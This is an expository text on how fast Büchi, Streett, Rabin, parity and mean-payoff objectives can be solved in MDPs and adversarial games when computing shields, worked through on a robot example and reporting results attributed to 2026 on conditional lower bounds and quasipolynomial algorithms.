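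## How fast can Büchi and Streett objectives be solved?

The time needed to compute a shield depends heavily on whether chance or an adversary decides the outcome of an action. If chance decides it, solving a Büchi or Streett objective takes about as long as computing the MEC decomposition. With an adversary, the time bounds are close to quadratic for Büchi objectives, and for Streett objectives they also grow factorially with the number of pairs.

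### Büchi objectives against an adversary

In an MDP, a Büchi objective takes only O(m) time beyond the MEC decomposition, and the robot's winning region is {h, d, c, w}. Now suppose that an adversary, not chance, decides whether each push gets the robot to the charger. The environment vertex for "push" still has an edge to c and an edge to h, but nothing forces the environment ever to choose c. The classical algorithm for Büchi games, which Chatterjee and Henzinger describe before improving on it, deletes losing vertices in rounds:

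1. Compute the agent's attractor to the targets. This is the earlier attractor with the roles swapped: an agent vertex joins when one of its edges leads in, and an environment vertex joins when all of its edges do.
2. Call everything outside that attractor the trap. From there the environment can avoid the targets forever. If the trap is empty, stop.
3. Compute the environment's attractor to the trap, delete it, and start again on the smaller graph.

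Every deleted vertex is losing, because the environment can force the run into the trap and keep it away from the targets. The agent can escape only to vertices that the algorithm deleted earlier, which are also losing. When the algorithm stops, the agent can force a visit to a target from every remaining vertex. The environment has no edge out of the remaining graph, and the agent always has an edge that stays in it, so after each visit the agent can force another. It needs no memory, since it can use the same edge each time it returns to a vertex.

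For the robot, the algorithm stops almost at once. The "push" vertex has an edge to h, so it does not join the attractor to c, and no other action leads to c. The attractor is therefore just {c}, and the other 14 vertices form the trap. The only action at c leads back to the hall, so step 3 deletes c as well, which leaves the winning region empty.

A strategy that wins against every choice of the environment also wins against chance, so the game's winning region always lies inside the MDP's. A designer can therefore miss a shield that would have worked by treating a random door as an adversary, or get a shield whose guarantee is false by treating a door as random when somebody can hold it shut.

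### From O(nm) to O(n²)

Each round takes O(m) time and deletes at least one vertex, so the classical algorithm takes O(nm) time. It can need many rounds even if the environment never has a choice. One example is a one-way corridor in which lobbies and chargers alternate. In a lobby the robot can wait or move on to the next charger, and after charging it must move on to the next lobby. The last lobby has no charger after it, so the robot can charge only finitely often and every vertex is losing. But the first round deletes only the last lobby and the charger before it. The robot can still wait in the lobby before that charger, so the algorithm deletes that lobby only in the next round. With 100,000 chargers, the algorithm needs about 100,000 rounds, and each one scans what remains of the corridor.

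Chatterjee and Henzinger avoid much of this scanning by looking for small traps first. As in their MEC algorithm, they search with a limit of 2ⁱ edges per vertex and treat any agent vertex over the limit as a possible escape. In games, however, an environment vertex belongs to a trap if just one of its edges stays inside, and a search that skips vertices with many edges could miss that edge. So the search also examines the first 2ⁱ incoming edges of every vertex, taking edges from non-target environment vertices first.

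Suppose the search finds a trap at limit 2ⁱ that it missed at limit 2ⁱ⁻¹. There are two possible reasons:

- The trap contains an agent vertex with more than 2ⁱ⁻¹ outgoing edges. All of them must lead to vertices in the trap.
- The trap contains a vertex with at least 2ⁱ⁻¹ incoming edges from non-target environment vertices. Those environment vertices can all move into the trap, so they belong to it too.

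Either way, the trap has at least 2ⁱ⁻¹ vertices. The searches up to that limit take time proportional to 2ⁱ · n, or to n per deleted vertex, so the total is O(n²).

This is a big improvement for dense graphs, but models for shields usually have few outcomes per action. With two edges per vertex, nm is only twice n². Chatterjee and Henzinger cite an older algorithm for such sparse graphs that takes O(n²/log n) time. On the same assumptions (hidden constants of 1 and a billion steps per second), a game with a million vertices takes 33 minutes at nm, 17 minutes at n² and 50 seconds at n²/log n. The MDP version takes 3 seconds. At a billion vertices, the game takes about a year at n²/log n, and the MDP takes 25 hours. These are worst-case times, and a game that needs only a few rounds takes a few linear-time scans.

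Chatterjee and Henzinger also show how to update the winning region when the agent's options change. The updates take O(nm) time in total over a sequence of deletions or a sequence of insertions, but neither version handles a mixture of the two. The MEC update handled only deletions, so this one is more useful when a designer adds actions one by one.

Some models, such as a warehouse with an unreliable door and an unpredictable forklift driver, contain both chance and an adversary. A linear-size translation reduces the question of who wins with probability 1 to solving an ordinary Büchi game, so the O(n²) bound applies there too.

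### What a fairness assumption changes

An adversary that keeps the door shut forever is a poor model of most doors, but a designer may not trust the probability of 1/2 either. A fairness assumption is a compromise. For the door, it says that if the robot pushes infinitely often, it gets through to the charger infinitely often. The robot then has to satisfy its specification only on runs where the assumption holds:

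$$(\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,\text{push} \rightarrow \mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,c) \rightarrow \mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,c$$

This objective simplifies to G F push, a Büchi objective with "push" as its target. If the robot pushes infinitely often, then either it charges infinitely often or the environment has broken the assumption, and the robot wins in both cases. If it pushes only finitely often, the assumption holds trivially and the robot loses, because pushing is the only way to the charger.

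The classical algorithm now gives a different answer, the winning region {h, d, c, w}, which is the same as for chance. In the first round, the agent's attractor to "push" contains these four vertices, and the trap consists of x, r and the three actions "continue", "take the ramp" and the loop at x. The algorithm deletes the five vertices in the trap, finds no trap in the second round and stops.

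An assumption should not be one that the agent can break by itself. Suppose the designer had assumed only that the robot gets through the door infinitely often, without the condition about pushing. The robot could then win by staying at the workbench forever, because it would never get through the door and the assumption would be false.

This result matches the one for MDPs because both rely on the same property. The proof that every run settles in an end component assumed that if the agent keeps repeating an action, every possible outcome of that action eventually occurs with probability 1. Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems*, identify this property as local fairness. A strategy that wins every locally fair run therefore wins with probability 1. For Büchi objectives, the converse also holds. If a memoryless strategy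 wins with probability 1, every fair run under it ends up repeatedly visiting all the vertices of some closed, connected set. That set must contain a target, because otherwise a random run could enter the set with positive probability and never visit a target again.

So a designer who assumes local fairness for every action can run the faster MDP algorithm without assuming particular probabilities. Fairness is also a weaker assumption than a fixed probability, because it doesn't bound waiting times, even on average. For example, a door that opens only on the 1st, 10th, 100th and 1,000th pushes, and so on, is fair, but the robot waits ten times longer each time.

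Mixing fair and adversarial actions is harder. Each assumption of the form "if this request occurs infinitely often, so does this grant" gives the agent another way to win, through a run in which the request occurs infinitely often but the grant only finitely often. Many such assumptions together produce a general Rabin objective, which can take a great deal of computation to solve. Assumptions that only list events that occur infinitely often lead to the GR(1) fragment, which takes less.

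### Streett objectives against chance

Suppose the robot must charge infinitely often and, if it visits the workbench infinitely often, must also carry finished parts across the ramp infinitely often. The first requirement is a Streett pair with every state as its request and c as its grant. The second is a Streett pair with w as its request and r as its grant.

In an MDP, the agent needs to reach a good end component, which Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2018), in *Symbolic Algorithms for Graphs and Markov Decision Processes with Fairness Objectives*, define as an end component that, for each pair, contains either no request or at least one grant. An agent that keeps trying every retained action there visits every state infinitely often, so it satisfies every pair. A MEC may fail this test and still contain a smaller end component that passes it. The algorithm therefore works as follows:

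1. Take a MEC and look for pairs with no grant in it. Mark their requests as bad states.
2. If there are no bad states, the MEC is good.
3. Otherwise delete the bad states, together with their attractor for chance. Find the MECs of what is left and repeat.

These deletions are safe because no good end component inside the MEC can contain a request whose grant is missing from the whole MEC.

The robot's main MEC, {h, d, c, w}, contains the charger but not the ramp, so w is bad. Deleting w and the action that leads to it leaves {h, d, c}, which is good. The other MEC, {x}, has no charger, so it contains no good end component. The final step computes the states from which the robot can reach {h, d, c} with probability 1. These include w, because the robot can return from the workbench to the hall. The robot can therefore do some work but must eventually stop visiting the workbench. It cannot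 deliver parts forever, because each trip across the ramp has a 10% chance of ending in a fall.

Each nested round removes all the requests of at least one pair, so the basic algorithm needs at most min(n, k) nested rounds of MEC decomposition. Chatterjee and colleagues avoid starting again after each deletion by using the data structure that gave them near-linear time for MECs. Their expected running time is near-linear in m + b, where b is the total size of the request and grant sets. The previous bound was O(min(n², m√(m log n)) + b log n). As with MECs, the older bound is better at realistic sizes. On the usual assumptions, a million vertices take about 13 seconds under the older bound and about 5 minutes under the near-linear one.

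The basic symbolic algorithm takes O(n² · min(n, k)) operations, and the 2018 paper on fairness objectives reduces this to O(n√(m log n)) with a lockstep search. The new implementation improved on the basic one by around 30% on several academic benchmarks. This gain is small given how far apart the bounds are, and a lockstep search did worst in Bansal and Singh's comparison of MEC algorithms, so it is far from certain that a designer would benefit from using lockstep search.

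### Streett objectives against an adversary

The environment wins a Streett game if, for at least one pair, the request occurs infinitely often and the grant only finitely often. This is a Rabin objective, so a Streett game is a Rabin game with the players' roles swapped. Exactly one player can win from each vertex, so an algorithm for either kind of game also solves the other.

Emerson and Jutla proved in the 1980s that deciding whether a player can win a Rabin game is NP-complete (recounted in Casares, Pilipczuk and colleagues, 2023, *Simple and tight complexity lower bounds for solving Rabin games*). Deciding whether the agent can win a Streett game is therefore coNP-complete, which implies that a "no" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The proof is a winning strategy for the environment, which has a Rabin objective. A player with a Rabin objective never needs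 memory, so the strategy is just one edge for each environment vertex. Once those edges are fixed, only the agent has choices left, and a fast search for good components confirms that it cannot win. No polynomial-time algorithm can find such a strategy in general unless P = NP.

Casares and colleagues show where the difficulty comes from by translating an ordering problem into a Rabin game. The problem is to order k items so that every clause in a list is true. Each clause contains up to four comparisons, such as "a comes before b", and is true if at least one of them holds. In the game, the environment repeatedly picks a clause and the Rabin player answers with one of its comparisons. One can define a Rabin pair for each item, where the good event is a comparison that puts the item later than another and the bad event is one that puts it earlier.

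If a valid order exists, the Rabin player always answers according to that order. After some point, the item latest in the order among those that come up infinitely often is never on the "earlier" side, so its pair is satisfied. If no valid order exists, any fixed set of answers contains a cycle, such as a before b, b before c and c before a. The environment can keep asking for those comparisons, and then every item that keeps coming up is on both sides infinitely often. Solving the game therefore means deciding whether any of the k! orders is valid.

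The running times of known algorithms for large graphs also include a factor of about k!. According to *Rabin Games Revisited* (Di Stasio and Vardi, 2026), Piterman and Pnueli's 2006 ranking algorithm takes O(m · nᵏ⁺¹ · k · k!) time and O(nk) space. The exponent of n grows with the number of pairs, k, so the algorithm is impractical for large graphs. For a million vertices and two pairs, the bound comes to about 250 million years.

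Later work removed k from that exponent. Calude and colleagues converted Rabin games into parity games and obtained a bound of kᴼ⁽ᵏ⁾ times a polynomial in n. But the parity game can be exponentially larger than the original, so this approach needs exponential space. *Rabin Games and Colourful Universal Trees* (2024) gives an algorithm that uses polynomial space and takes roughly nm · k! time, with the factorial raised to a power that tends to 1 as k grows.

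The table below compares that bound with the deterministic bound for MDPs, ignoring the extra power and logarithmic factors in the game bound.

| Streett pairs, k | Game, 1,000 vertices | Game, 1 million vertices | MDP, 1 million vertices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 milliseconds | 33 minutes | 13 seconds |
| 2 | 4 milliseconds | 67 minutes | 13 seconds |
| 5 | 0.2 seconds | 2.8 days | 13 seconds |
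| 10 | 2 hours | 230 years | 13 seconds |

A Streett game with two or three pairs is therefore practical to solve if the shield needs solving only once. Ten pairs are feasible only on small graphs, unless the game is much easier than the worst case. In an MDP, the number of pairs hardly matters.

Di Stasio and Vardi revisit an algorithm that can avoid the factorial. It is implicit in a proof that Michael Rabin published in 1972, and it repeatedly simplifies the game and solves the smaller games that result. A direct implementation may solve the same subproblem many times, which produces the factorial. Storing each answer removes the factorial, but the number of possible subproblems is exponential in the number of states. This could be faster for a small graph with many pairs, but a shield usually has a large graph with few pairs. Di Stasio and Vardi also note that synthesis tools usually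 convert Rabin games to parity games instead of solving them directly.

### Conditional lower bounds

For most of these problems, researchers cannot directly rule out much faster algorithms. They instead prove conditional lower bounds, which show that a faster algorithm for one problem could be used to solve another problem faster than is conjectured to be possible.

The main hypotheses here concern satisfiability and matrix multiplication. A 3-SAT formula is made of clauses, each listing three conditions on true-or-false variables, at least one of which must hold. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of the variables satisfies every clause. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that, for some δ > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with N variables in time 2^(δN). The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is that, as longer clauses are allowed, the time needed gets arbitrarily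 close to 2^N, which is hardly better than trying every assignment. The Boolean matrix multiplication (BMM) conjecture is that no "combinatorial" algorithm multiplies two n × n matrices of zeros and ones in time O(n^(3−ε)) for any ε > 0. "Combinatorial" excludes algebraic shortcuts, whose large constant factors make them impractical. All the graph algorithms described above are combinatorial.

Casares and colleagues proved that if the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) holds, no algorithm solves Rabin games in time 2^(o(k log k)) times a polynomial in n. Since k! is about 2^(k log k), a factorial dependence on k would then be close to the best possible for algorithms that are polynomial in the size of the graph. The same bound follows from earlier work by Calude and colleagues, but the newer proof is much simpler.

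The 2018 planning paper used both SETH and the BMM conjecture. Its coverage problem is to decide whether the agent can reach each of k target sets when it does not know in advance which one it will need, like a patrol robot that might get an alarm from any of k rooms. In a plain graph this takes linear time. In MDPs and games, simple algorithms handle the targets one at a time, and the paper shows that under either hypothesis no algorithm is substantially faster than k · m. If the agent must instead visit the targets in sequence, the k · m bound holds for games but MDPs have a faster algorithm, so the adversary makes this task provably harder if one of the hypotheses holds.

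*Model and Objective Separation with Conditional Lower Bounds: Disjunction is Harder than Conjunction* (2016) proves similar separations for Büchi and Streett objectives. One concerns whether there is a single target, out of several, that the agent can visit infinitely often. In a graph, one search for a reachable target on a cycle answers this. In an MDP, treating all the targets as one can give the wrong answer. Suppose a lift takes the robot permanently to the north or the south wing, each with probability 1/2, and each wing has a charger. The robot can charge infinitely often with probability 1, but it can use the north charger infinitely often with probability only 1/2, and the same is true of the south charger. The paper also separates Streett from Rabin objectives in MDPs. Streett objectives, which require all pairs to hold, have faster algorithms than the conditional lower bound allows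 for Rabin objectives, which require only one pair to hold.

These bounds are not much of an obstacle for shields, because with ten targets and two million edges, k · m is only 20 million steps. The bound for Rabin games would matter more, since it would rule out any large improvement for Streett games with many pairs.

### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In late October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs that ETH is false. OpenAI's algorithm decides satisfiability for any fixed clause length in time

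$$2^{O(N \log\log N / \sqrt{\log N})}$$

times a polynomial in the size of the formula, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The exponent grows more slowly than any constant multiple of N, which contradicts ETH. SETH implies ETH, so SETH is false too. An internal Claude model found Anthropic's algorithm without human input, as Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) records, and both companies have machine-checked proofs in Lean. A simpler refutation had appeared by the end of November, as Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports.

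| Lower bound | Hypothesis | Effect of the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Rabin and Streett games: no 2^(o(k log k)) · nᴼ⁽¹⁾ algorithm | ETH | Bound loses its support |
| Coverage in MDPs and games, sequential targets in games: about k · m | SETH | This argument loses its support |
| The same k · m bounds | BMM conjecture | None |
| Rabin and Streett games: no polynomial-time algorithm | P ≠ NP | None |

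A bound that loses its support may still be true. SETH implies the orthogonal vectors conjecture, which says that searching two lists of N binary vectors for a pair with no 1 in the same position takes close to N² time. This weaker conjecture could hold even though SETH is false, and it still supports any bound whose proof needs nothing stronger. The 2016 separations that follow from the matrix multiplication conjecture also keep their support, while those that follow from SETH alone have lost it.

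The remaining hypotheses deserve less confidence than they did a year ago, though. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) describes how two other popular hypotheses were refuted in the same month. The first was that finding three numbers in a list that sum to zero takes essentially quadratic time, and Anthropic found an algorithm that takes O(n^1.9992). The second was that computing all shortest paths in a graph takes essentially cubic time, and Anthropic reduced that to O(n^2.9995) for integer weights. The BMM conjecture is not among those refuted in that account, but researchers had believed the two refuted hypotheses just as widely.

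The exponent for algebraic matrix multiplication fell to 2.25 in October, and OpenAI then proved that this is optimal, according to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). This does not contradict the BMM conjecture, which excludes algebraic methods, but it weakens a related conjecture about finding triangles in graphs, which includes them. For a graph with m edges, the conjectured minimum time falls from about m^1.41 to m^1.38, which is still more than linear.

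None of this makes a shield faster to compute. The lower-bound proofs translate satisfiability into games, so a fast algorithm for games would give a fast algorithm for satisfiability, but the reverse does not follow. Solving Rabin games is in NP, so one can translate a game into a formula, but a direct translation needs variables for the choice of edge at each vertex. The new algorithm would then take time close to exponential in the number of vertices, which may be a million, whereas existing game algorithms are exponential only in the number of pairs, which may be three. *The Exponential Time Refutation* describes the same obstacle for the travelling salesman problem, whose translation into 3-SAT also creates too many variables for the new algorithm to help.

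Even for satisfiability itself, the improvement appears only for formulas too large for any computer to store. With a million variables and a hidden constant of 1, the new exponent would still be about 0.97 N. The actual algorithm is worse. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from its parameters that it tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. A better version might lower that threshold, but Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that no version will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method that practical satisfiability solvers use.

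## How fast can parity games be solved?

Solvers receive most omega-regular specifications as parity games, including many that were first written as Rabin or Streett objectives. Solving a parity objective in an MDP takes only a few MEC decompositions. For more than three decades, nobody knew whether a polynomial-time algorithm existed for games against an adversary, and an answer came only in November 2026.

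### Turning a specification into priorities

Any omega-regular specification can be expressed as a deterministic parity automaton. The product of this automaton with the game graph is a parity game in which each state takes the priority of its automaton state. Some works, including *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026), use the lowest priority seen infinitely often instead of the highest. Renumbering the priorities converts between the two conventions.

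A single list of numbers can express every such specification. The most general kind, a Muller objective, lists which sets of events are acceptable as the set that occurs infinitely often. *History-Deterministic Parity Automata* (2025) recounts that Gurevich and Harrington converted Muller games into parity games with a latest appearance record, a list of all the events in which each event moves to the front when it occurs. Events that stop occurring sink to the back and stay there, so if exactly j events keep occurring, they eventually fill the first j places. From then on, events move to the front from place j infinitely often and never from further back. The construction gives a move from any place i the priority 2i if the events in the first i places form an acceptable set, and 2i − 1 otherwise. The highest priority seen infinitely often is then even exactly when the run is acceptable.

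The graph must include the list, and five events have 120 possible orders, so the graph can become 120 times larger. Translating from temporal logic can enlarge it even more. Calude, Jain and colleagues (2017), in *Deciding Parity Games in Quasipolynomial Time*, cite a construction by Piterman that turns a nondeterministic Büchi automaton with N states into a parity automaton with up to 2 · Nᴺ · N! states and 2N priorities. The upper bound is 324 states for N = 3 and 750,000 for N = 5.

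From every vertex, either the agent or the environment has a winning strategy that always takes the same edge from a given vertex, so neither player needs any memory beyond the current product state.

Memoryless strategies also make answers easy to check, because a memoryless winning strategy is a short proof that its player wins, as with the "no" answers in Streett games. In parity games, whichever player wins has one, so "yes" answers have short proofs too, and the problem is in both NP and coNP. *Solving Parity Games via Priority Promotion* (2016) compares this status to that of integer factorization.

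For the robot, take the specification "never fall, and if you use the workbench infinitely often, then charge infinitely often". The charger c gets priority 2, the workbench w and the fallen state x get priority 1, and every other state gets 0. A robot that keeps working and charging visits priority 2 infinitely often, so it succeeds. If it keeps working but charges only finitely often, the highest priority it visits infinitely often is 1, so it fails. If it eventually stops working, it may visit only priority 0 from then on, which is even, so it succeeds without charging.

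### Parity objectives against chance

In an MDP, the agent needs to reach an end component whose highest priority is even, since it can visit every state there infinitely often. The search for such components resembles the one for Streett objectives:

1. Take a MEC and find its highest priority.
2. If that priority is even, the MEC is winning.
3. If it is odd, delete the states that have it, together with their attractor for chance. Find the MECs of what is left and repeat.

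The deletion is safe because the highest priority in any end component containing one of those states would be that same odd number. After the search, the usual O(m) step finds the states from which the agent can reach a winning component with probability 1.

The robot's main MEC, {h, d, c, w}, has highest priority 2, so the algorithm classifies it as winning without deleting anything. The other MEC, {x}, has highest priority 1, and nothing is left after the algorithm deletes x. If the charger loses power, visiting c no longer counts, so c's priority drops to 0 and the highest priority in the main MEC becomes 1. The algorithm then deletes w and the action that leads to it, which leaves {h, d, c} with highest priority 0. The robot can still win from w, but only if it returns to the hall and eventually stops going back to w.

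Each repetition removes an odd priority, so the number of rounds of MEC decomposition is at most the number of odd priorities plus one. With priorities 0 to 3, the algorithm needs at most three rounds. On the earlier assumptions (two edges per vertex, hidden constants of 1 and a billion steps per second), it would take less than 9 seconds on a graph with a million vertices. With 20 priorities, it would take about half a minute.

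### Zielonka's recursive algorithm

Now suppose an adversary controls both the door and the ramp. Zielonka's algorithm solves the resulting game by removing the highest priority, p, and solving what remains. We call the player who benefits from p the favoured player. This is the agent if p is even and the environment if p is odd.

1. Compute the favoured player's attractor to the vertices with priority p, and set it aside.
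2. Solve the rest of the graph recursively.
3. If the opponent wins nowhere in the rest, the favoured player wins everywhere.
4. Otherwise, compute the opponent's attractor to the region that it wins. The opponent wins from all of it. Remove it and solve the remaining graph from the beginning.

Step 3 is correct because the favoured player can follow its winning strategy in the rest of the graph and force a visit to p whenever the run enters the attractor. If the run enters the attractor infinitely often, p is the highest priority seen infinitely often. If not, the run eventually stays in the rest of the graph, where the favoured player wins. Step 4 is correct because the favoured player has no edge from the rest of the graph into the attractor from step 1, so it cannot leave the opponent's winning region.

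In the robot's game, vertex c has the highest priority, 2. The environment can answer every push by sending the robot back to the hall, so the agent's attractor to c contains only c. The algorithm removes c and solves the game on the other 14 vertices.

Their highest priority is 1, at w and x. The environment's attractor to these two contains r, where the environment can make the robot fall. It also contains the actions "go to the workbench", "stay", "take the ramp" and "continue", and the loop at x. The six remaining vertices are the hall, the door and the actions "go to the door", "push", "leave" and "return". They all have priority 0, so the agent wins from them. The agent also wins from w, because the robot can return to the hall from there. The environment wins from r and x, and from the three actions that lead to them or stay there.

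The environment cannot force the robot into this losing region from anywhere else. The algorithm removes the region's five vertices and solves the other ten from the beginning. It again sets aside c, then w, and finds that the agent wins around the hall and the door. This time the environment wins nowhere, so the winning region is {h, d, c, w}.

When the robot had to charge forever, an adversarial door left it with no winning states. It now wins because the new specification allows it to stop working. It can walk to the door and push forever, and it still satisfies the specification if the environment ever lets it through.

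Each repetition of step 4 removes at least one vertex, so there are at most n repetitions, and each one solves a game with one fewer priority. The total running time is therefore at most about m · n^(d−1), where d is the number of distinct priorities. For d = 2 this gives O(nm), the same as the classical Büchi algorithm. The bound is polynomial for any fixed d, but the exponent grows with d. According to Calude and colleagues, later algorithms reduced the exponent to roughly d/2 and then d/3, plus a constant in each case. Another algorithm took about n^√n time regardless of the number of priorities.

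### Quasipolynomial time

In 2017, Calude and colleagues replaced the d in the exponent with log d. Their algorithm starts from the fact that memoryless strategies suffice. If the winner uses one, every loop in the run has a highest priority that favours the winner, since otherwise the opponent could repeat the loop forever and win. A referee could therefore end the game as soon as the run completed a loop. But recognising a loop by remembering the visited vertices takes around n log n bits, and adding this information to the game graph would make it exponentially large.

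Calude and colleagues found a much shorter record. It has a slot for each i from 0 to about log n + 2, and slot i can track a sequence of 2ⁱ visited vertices. The vertices need not be consecutive, but the highest priority between each one and the next must favour the player who keeps the record. The slot stores only one number, the highest priority seen at or after the end of the sequence.

The slots work much like a binary counter. When a favourable priority arrives, several short sequences can combine into a longer one, just as adding 1 to 0111 gives 1000. An unfavourable priority clears all but the longest of the sequences it outranks, and blocks that one until a higher favourable priority arrives or a newer sequence takes its place.

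Once a sequence has more than 2n vertices, it must contain the same vertex twice with the same player to move. All the highest priorities in between are favourable, so the run has completed a favourable loop and the game can end there with a winner. This turns the parity game into a reachability game, in which the goal is to reach a finished record, and an attractor computation can solve it.

There are about log n + 3 slots with d + 1 possible values each, so the number of records is about (d + 1)^(log n + 3). Since (d + 1)^(log n) equals n^(log(d + 1)), the number of priorities enters the exponent only through its logarithm. The full bound is

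$$O\left(n^{\lceil \log d \rceil + 6}\right)$$

When d is less than log n, the bound improves to O(n⁵). Another version of the analysis gives O(2ᵈ · n⁴) for every d. The exponent of n does not depend on d in either bound, so parity games are fixed-parameter tractable in the number of priorities. The original algorithm also needed quasipolynomial memory, which later versions reduced to nearly linear in n.

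The same approach cannot give a polynomial bound. The record is an example of a separating automaton, which reads the priorities of a run, accepts if every loop favours the agent and rejects if every loop favours the environment. It may accept or reject any other run. Wojciech Czerwiński and colleagues proved in 2018 that every separating automaton for parity games needs a quasipolynomial number of states, because each one contains a universal tree and universal trees must be that large. A universal tree is an ordered tree into which every ordered tree with n leaves and a given height fits.

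This obstacle hardly affects shields, because it matters only when d is well above log n. For a million vertices, log n is about 20, and few specifications need more than 20 priorities.

### A million vertices and four priorities

The following table applies several bounds to the same graph with a million vertices and priorities 0 to 3, on the same assumptions.

| Setting and method | Bound | Worst-case time |
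|---|---|---|
| MDP, repeated MEC decomposition | 3 · m^1.5 | 8.5 seconds |
| Game, treated as a Streett game with two pairs | about nm · 2! | 67 minutes |
| Game, Zielonka | m · n³ | 63 million years |
| Game, Calude and colleagues, 2ᵈ form | 2⁴ · n⁴ | 500 million years |
| Game, Calude and colleagues, small-d form | n⁵ | 32 trillion years |
| Game, Calude and colleagues, general form | n⁸ | 3 × 10³¹ years |

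The Streett figure applies because a parity objective is a special case of a Streett objective. Each odd priority is a request, and the higher even priorities are its grants. Priorities 0 to 3 give two pairs, and the pair for priority 3 has no possible grant. The estimate leaves out logarithmic factors, and two factors of log n would raise it from 67 minutes to about 19 days.

All five bounds for games are valid, so a large number in the last column mainly reflects how loose the bound is and does not show that the game is hard. With only four priorities, the quasipolynomial algorithm has a worse bound than Zielonka's because it was designed for many priorities and its bound has high fixed exponents.

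Zielonka's bound is also loose because it is calculated as if each repetition removed only one vertex. The robot's game has three priorities, 15 vertices and 20 edges, so the bound is 20 · 15² = 4,500 steps. Solving the game takes ten attractor computations, each checking at most 20 edges. In larger games, too, one attractor often contains a large part of the graph.

### Solvers in practice

The available comparisons favour Zielonka's older, recursive algorithm. Friedmann and Lange compared solvers and found it the most useful in practice, as Calude and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that introduced the quasipolynomial method. Lecture notes from a course by Bernd Finkbeiner, *AGV 11.4 -- Parity Games*, also describe the quasipolynomial algorithms as not yet performing well. Notes are weak evidence by themselves, but this poor performance is unsurprising because the number of possible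 records is very large.

Priority promotion, introduced in the 2016 paper, avoids some of the work that Zielonka's algorithm repeats. Like that algorithm, it goes through the priorities from highest to lowest and computes an attractor for each. Suppose it finds a region that one player wins unless the opponent escapes into regions with higher priorities. If those regions also favour the same player, the algorithm merges the new region into the lowest of them and continues from there.

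In the robot's game, the algorithm puts c in the region for priority 2, and w, x, r and their actions in the region for priority 1. The hall, the door and their actions form the region for priority 0. The environment can leave this last region only by opening the door, which leads to c. The algorithm therefore promotes the hall and the door to priority 2 and computes the agent's attractor again, which adds w. The environment now has no escape, so the agent wins from h, d, c and w. Priority promotion solves the part around the hall and the door only once, whereas Zielonka's algorithm had to solve it twice.

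Researchers can compare such methods in Oink, a tool that runs many parity game solvers. *Data Structures for Finite Downsets of Natural Vectors* (2025) adds a solver to Oink that counts visits to odd priorities, and tests it on games from the 2024 reactive synthesis competition and an older collection by Keiren. The competition has a track for parity solvers, so developers have tuned their solvers extensively on games of this kind.

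Those benchmarks come mostly from verification and synthesis, and a shield's product graph may have a different structure. Zielonka's recursive algorithm also takes exponential time on some artificial families of games. A sensible designer would run a recursive solver with a time limit and try another method if it doesn't finish. Since the graph must be solved before deployment, a failed attempt wastes computing time but doesn't endanger anyone.

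### Mean-payoff and stochastic games

Parity games belong to a larger family of games for which researchers spent decades without finding polynomial-time algorithms. In a mean-payoff game, each edge has a numerical reward, and the agent tries to maximise the average reward per step over an infinite run. A parity game becomes a mean-payoff game if every edge leaving a vertex of priority p is given the reward (−n)ᵖ.

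For the robot, n = 15. Edges out of the charger have weight 225, those out of the workbench or the fallen state have weight −15, and all others have weight 1. A loop from the hall to the workbench and back totals −12, and one through the door and the charger totals 230. In any loop that visits each vertex at most once, the weights from the highest priority outweigh all the others combined, so the total is positive exactly when that priority is even.

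Some individual runs satisfy one objective but not the other. A robot that works 100 times between charges satisfies the parity objective, but the rewards in each such cycle total 230 − 1,200 = −970. The winning regions are still the same because both players can use memoryless strategies in either game, and the run then ends in a simple loop. A shield built directly on the rewards would be stricter than the specification requires.

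No polynomial-time translation is known in the other direction, according to *The Number of Tropical Order Types and Coherent Matching Fields* (2026). The quasipolynomial algorithm of 2017 therefore did not carry over to mean-payoff games or to simple stochastic games, in which the agent tries to maximise its probability of reaching a target against an adversary and chance.

In October 2026, Soleymani and Farina closed both gaps with *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, which solves a more general problem. Each vertex has a value, and an update recomputes every value from those of the vertex's successors. The agent's vertices take the maximum, the environment's take the minimum, and chance vertices take the average. The correct values are those that the update leaves unchanged. Value iteration, which repeats the update, may need exponentially many repetitions to find them.

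Soleymani and Farina instead keep a box that contains the correct list of values. In each round, they shrink the box along every coordinate by moving one of the two faces inward by an eighth of the box's width. The hard part is choosing a face that can move without cutting off the solution. They split the coordinates into two halves, solve each half recursively with the other fixed at the centre of the box, and use the results as weak evidence about which faces are safe to move. A boosting method, which combines many weak predictions by a weighted vote, then makes the choice reliable.

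With N vertices, a precision of ε and a parameter γ that measures how strongly the update pulls values together, the algorithm takes

$$\left(\log \frac{1}{\gamma\varepsilon}\right)^{O(\log^2 N)}$$

steps. This is quasipolynomial for simple stochastic games, and known translations extend the result to mean-payoff games and stochastic parity games. It is hopeless as a practical method at the size of a shield. With a million vertices, a hidden constant of 1 and log(1/γε) = 100, the bound is around 10⁸⁰⁰ steps.

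OpenAI published quasipolynomial algorithms for several of the same games at the same time. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) describes the release of 722 manuscripts that included them, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists them as one family. Soleymani and Farina explain that OpenAI's algorithms rely on monotonicity, meaning that raising one vertex's value never lowers another's in the update. Their own method needs neither monotonicity nor an explicit game graph.

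A third result from October comes closer to explaining why solvers perform well. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, 2026) studies policy iteration, which starts with any strategy and keeps switching to edges that improve it. This method is fast in practice but takes exponential time in the worst case. The paper proves that variants of it take polynomial time on average when small random noise is added to the rewards. The hard cases therefore depend on exact reward values, at least for mean-payoff games.

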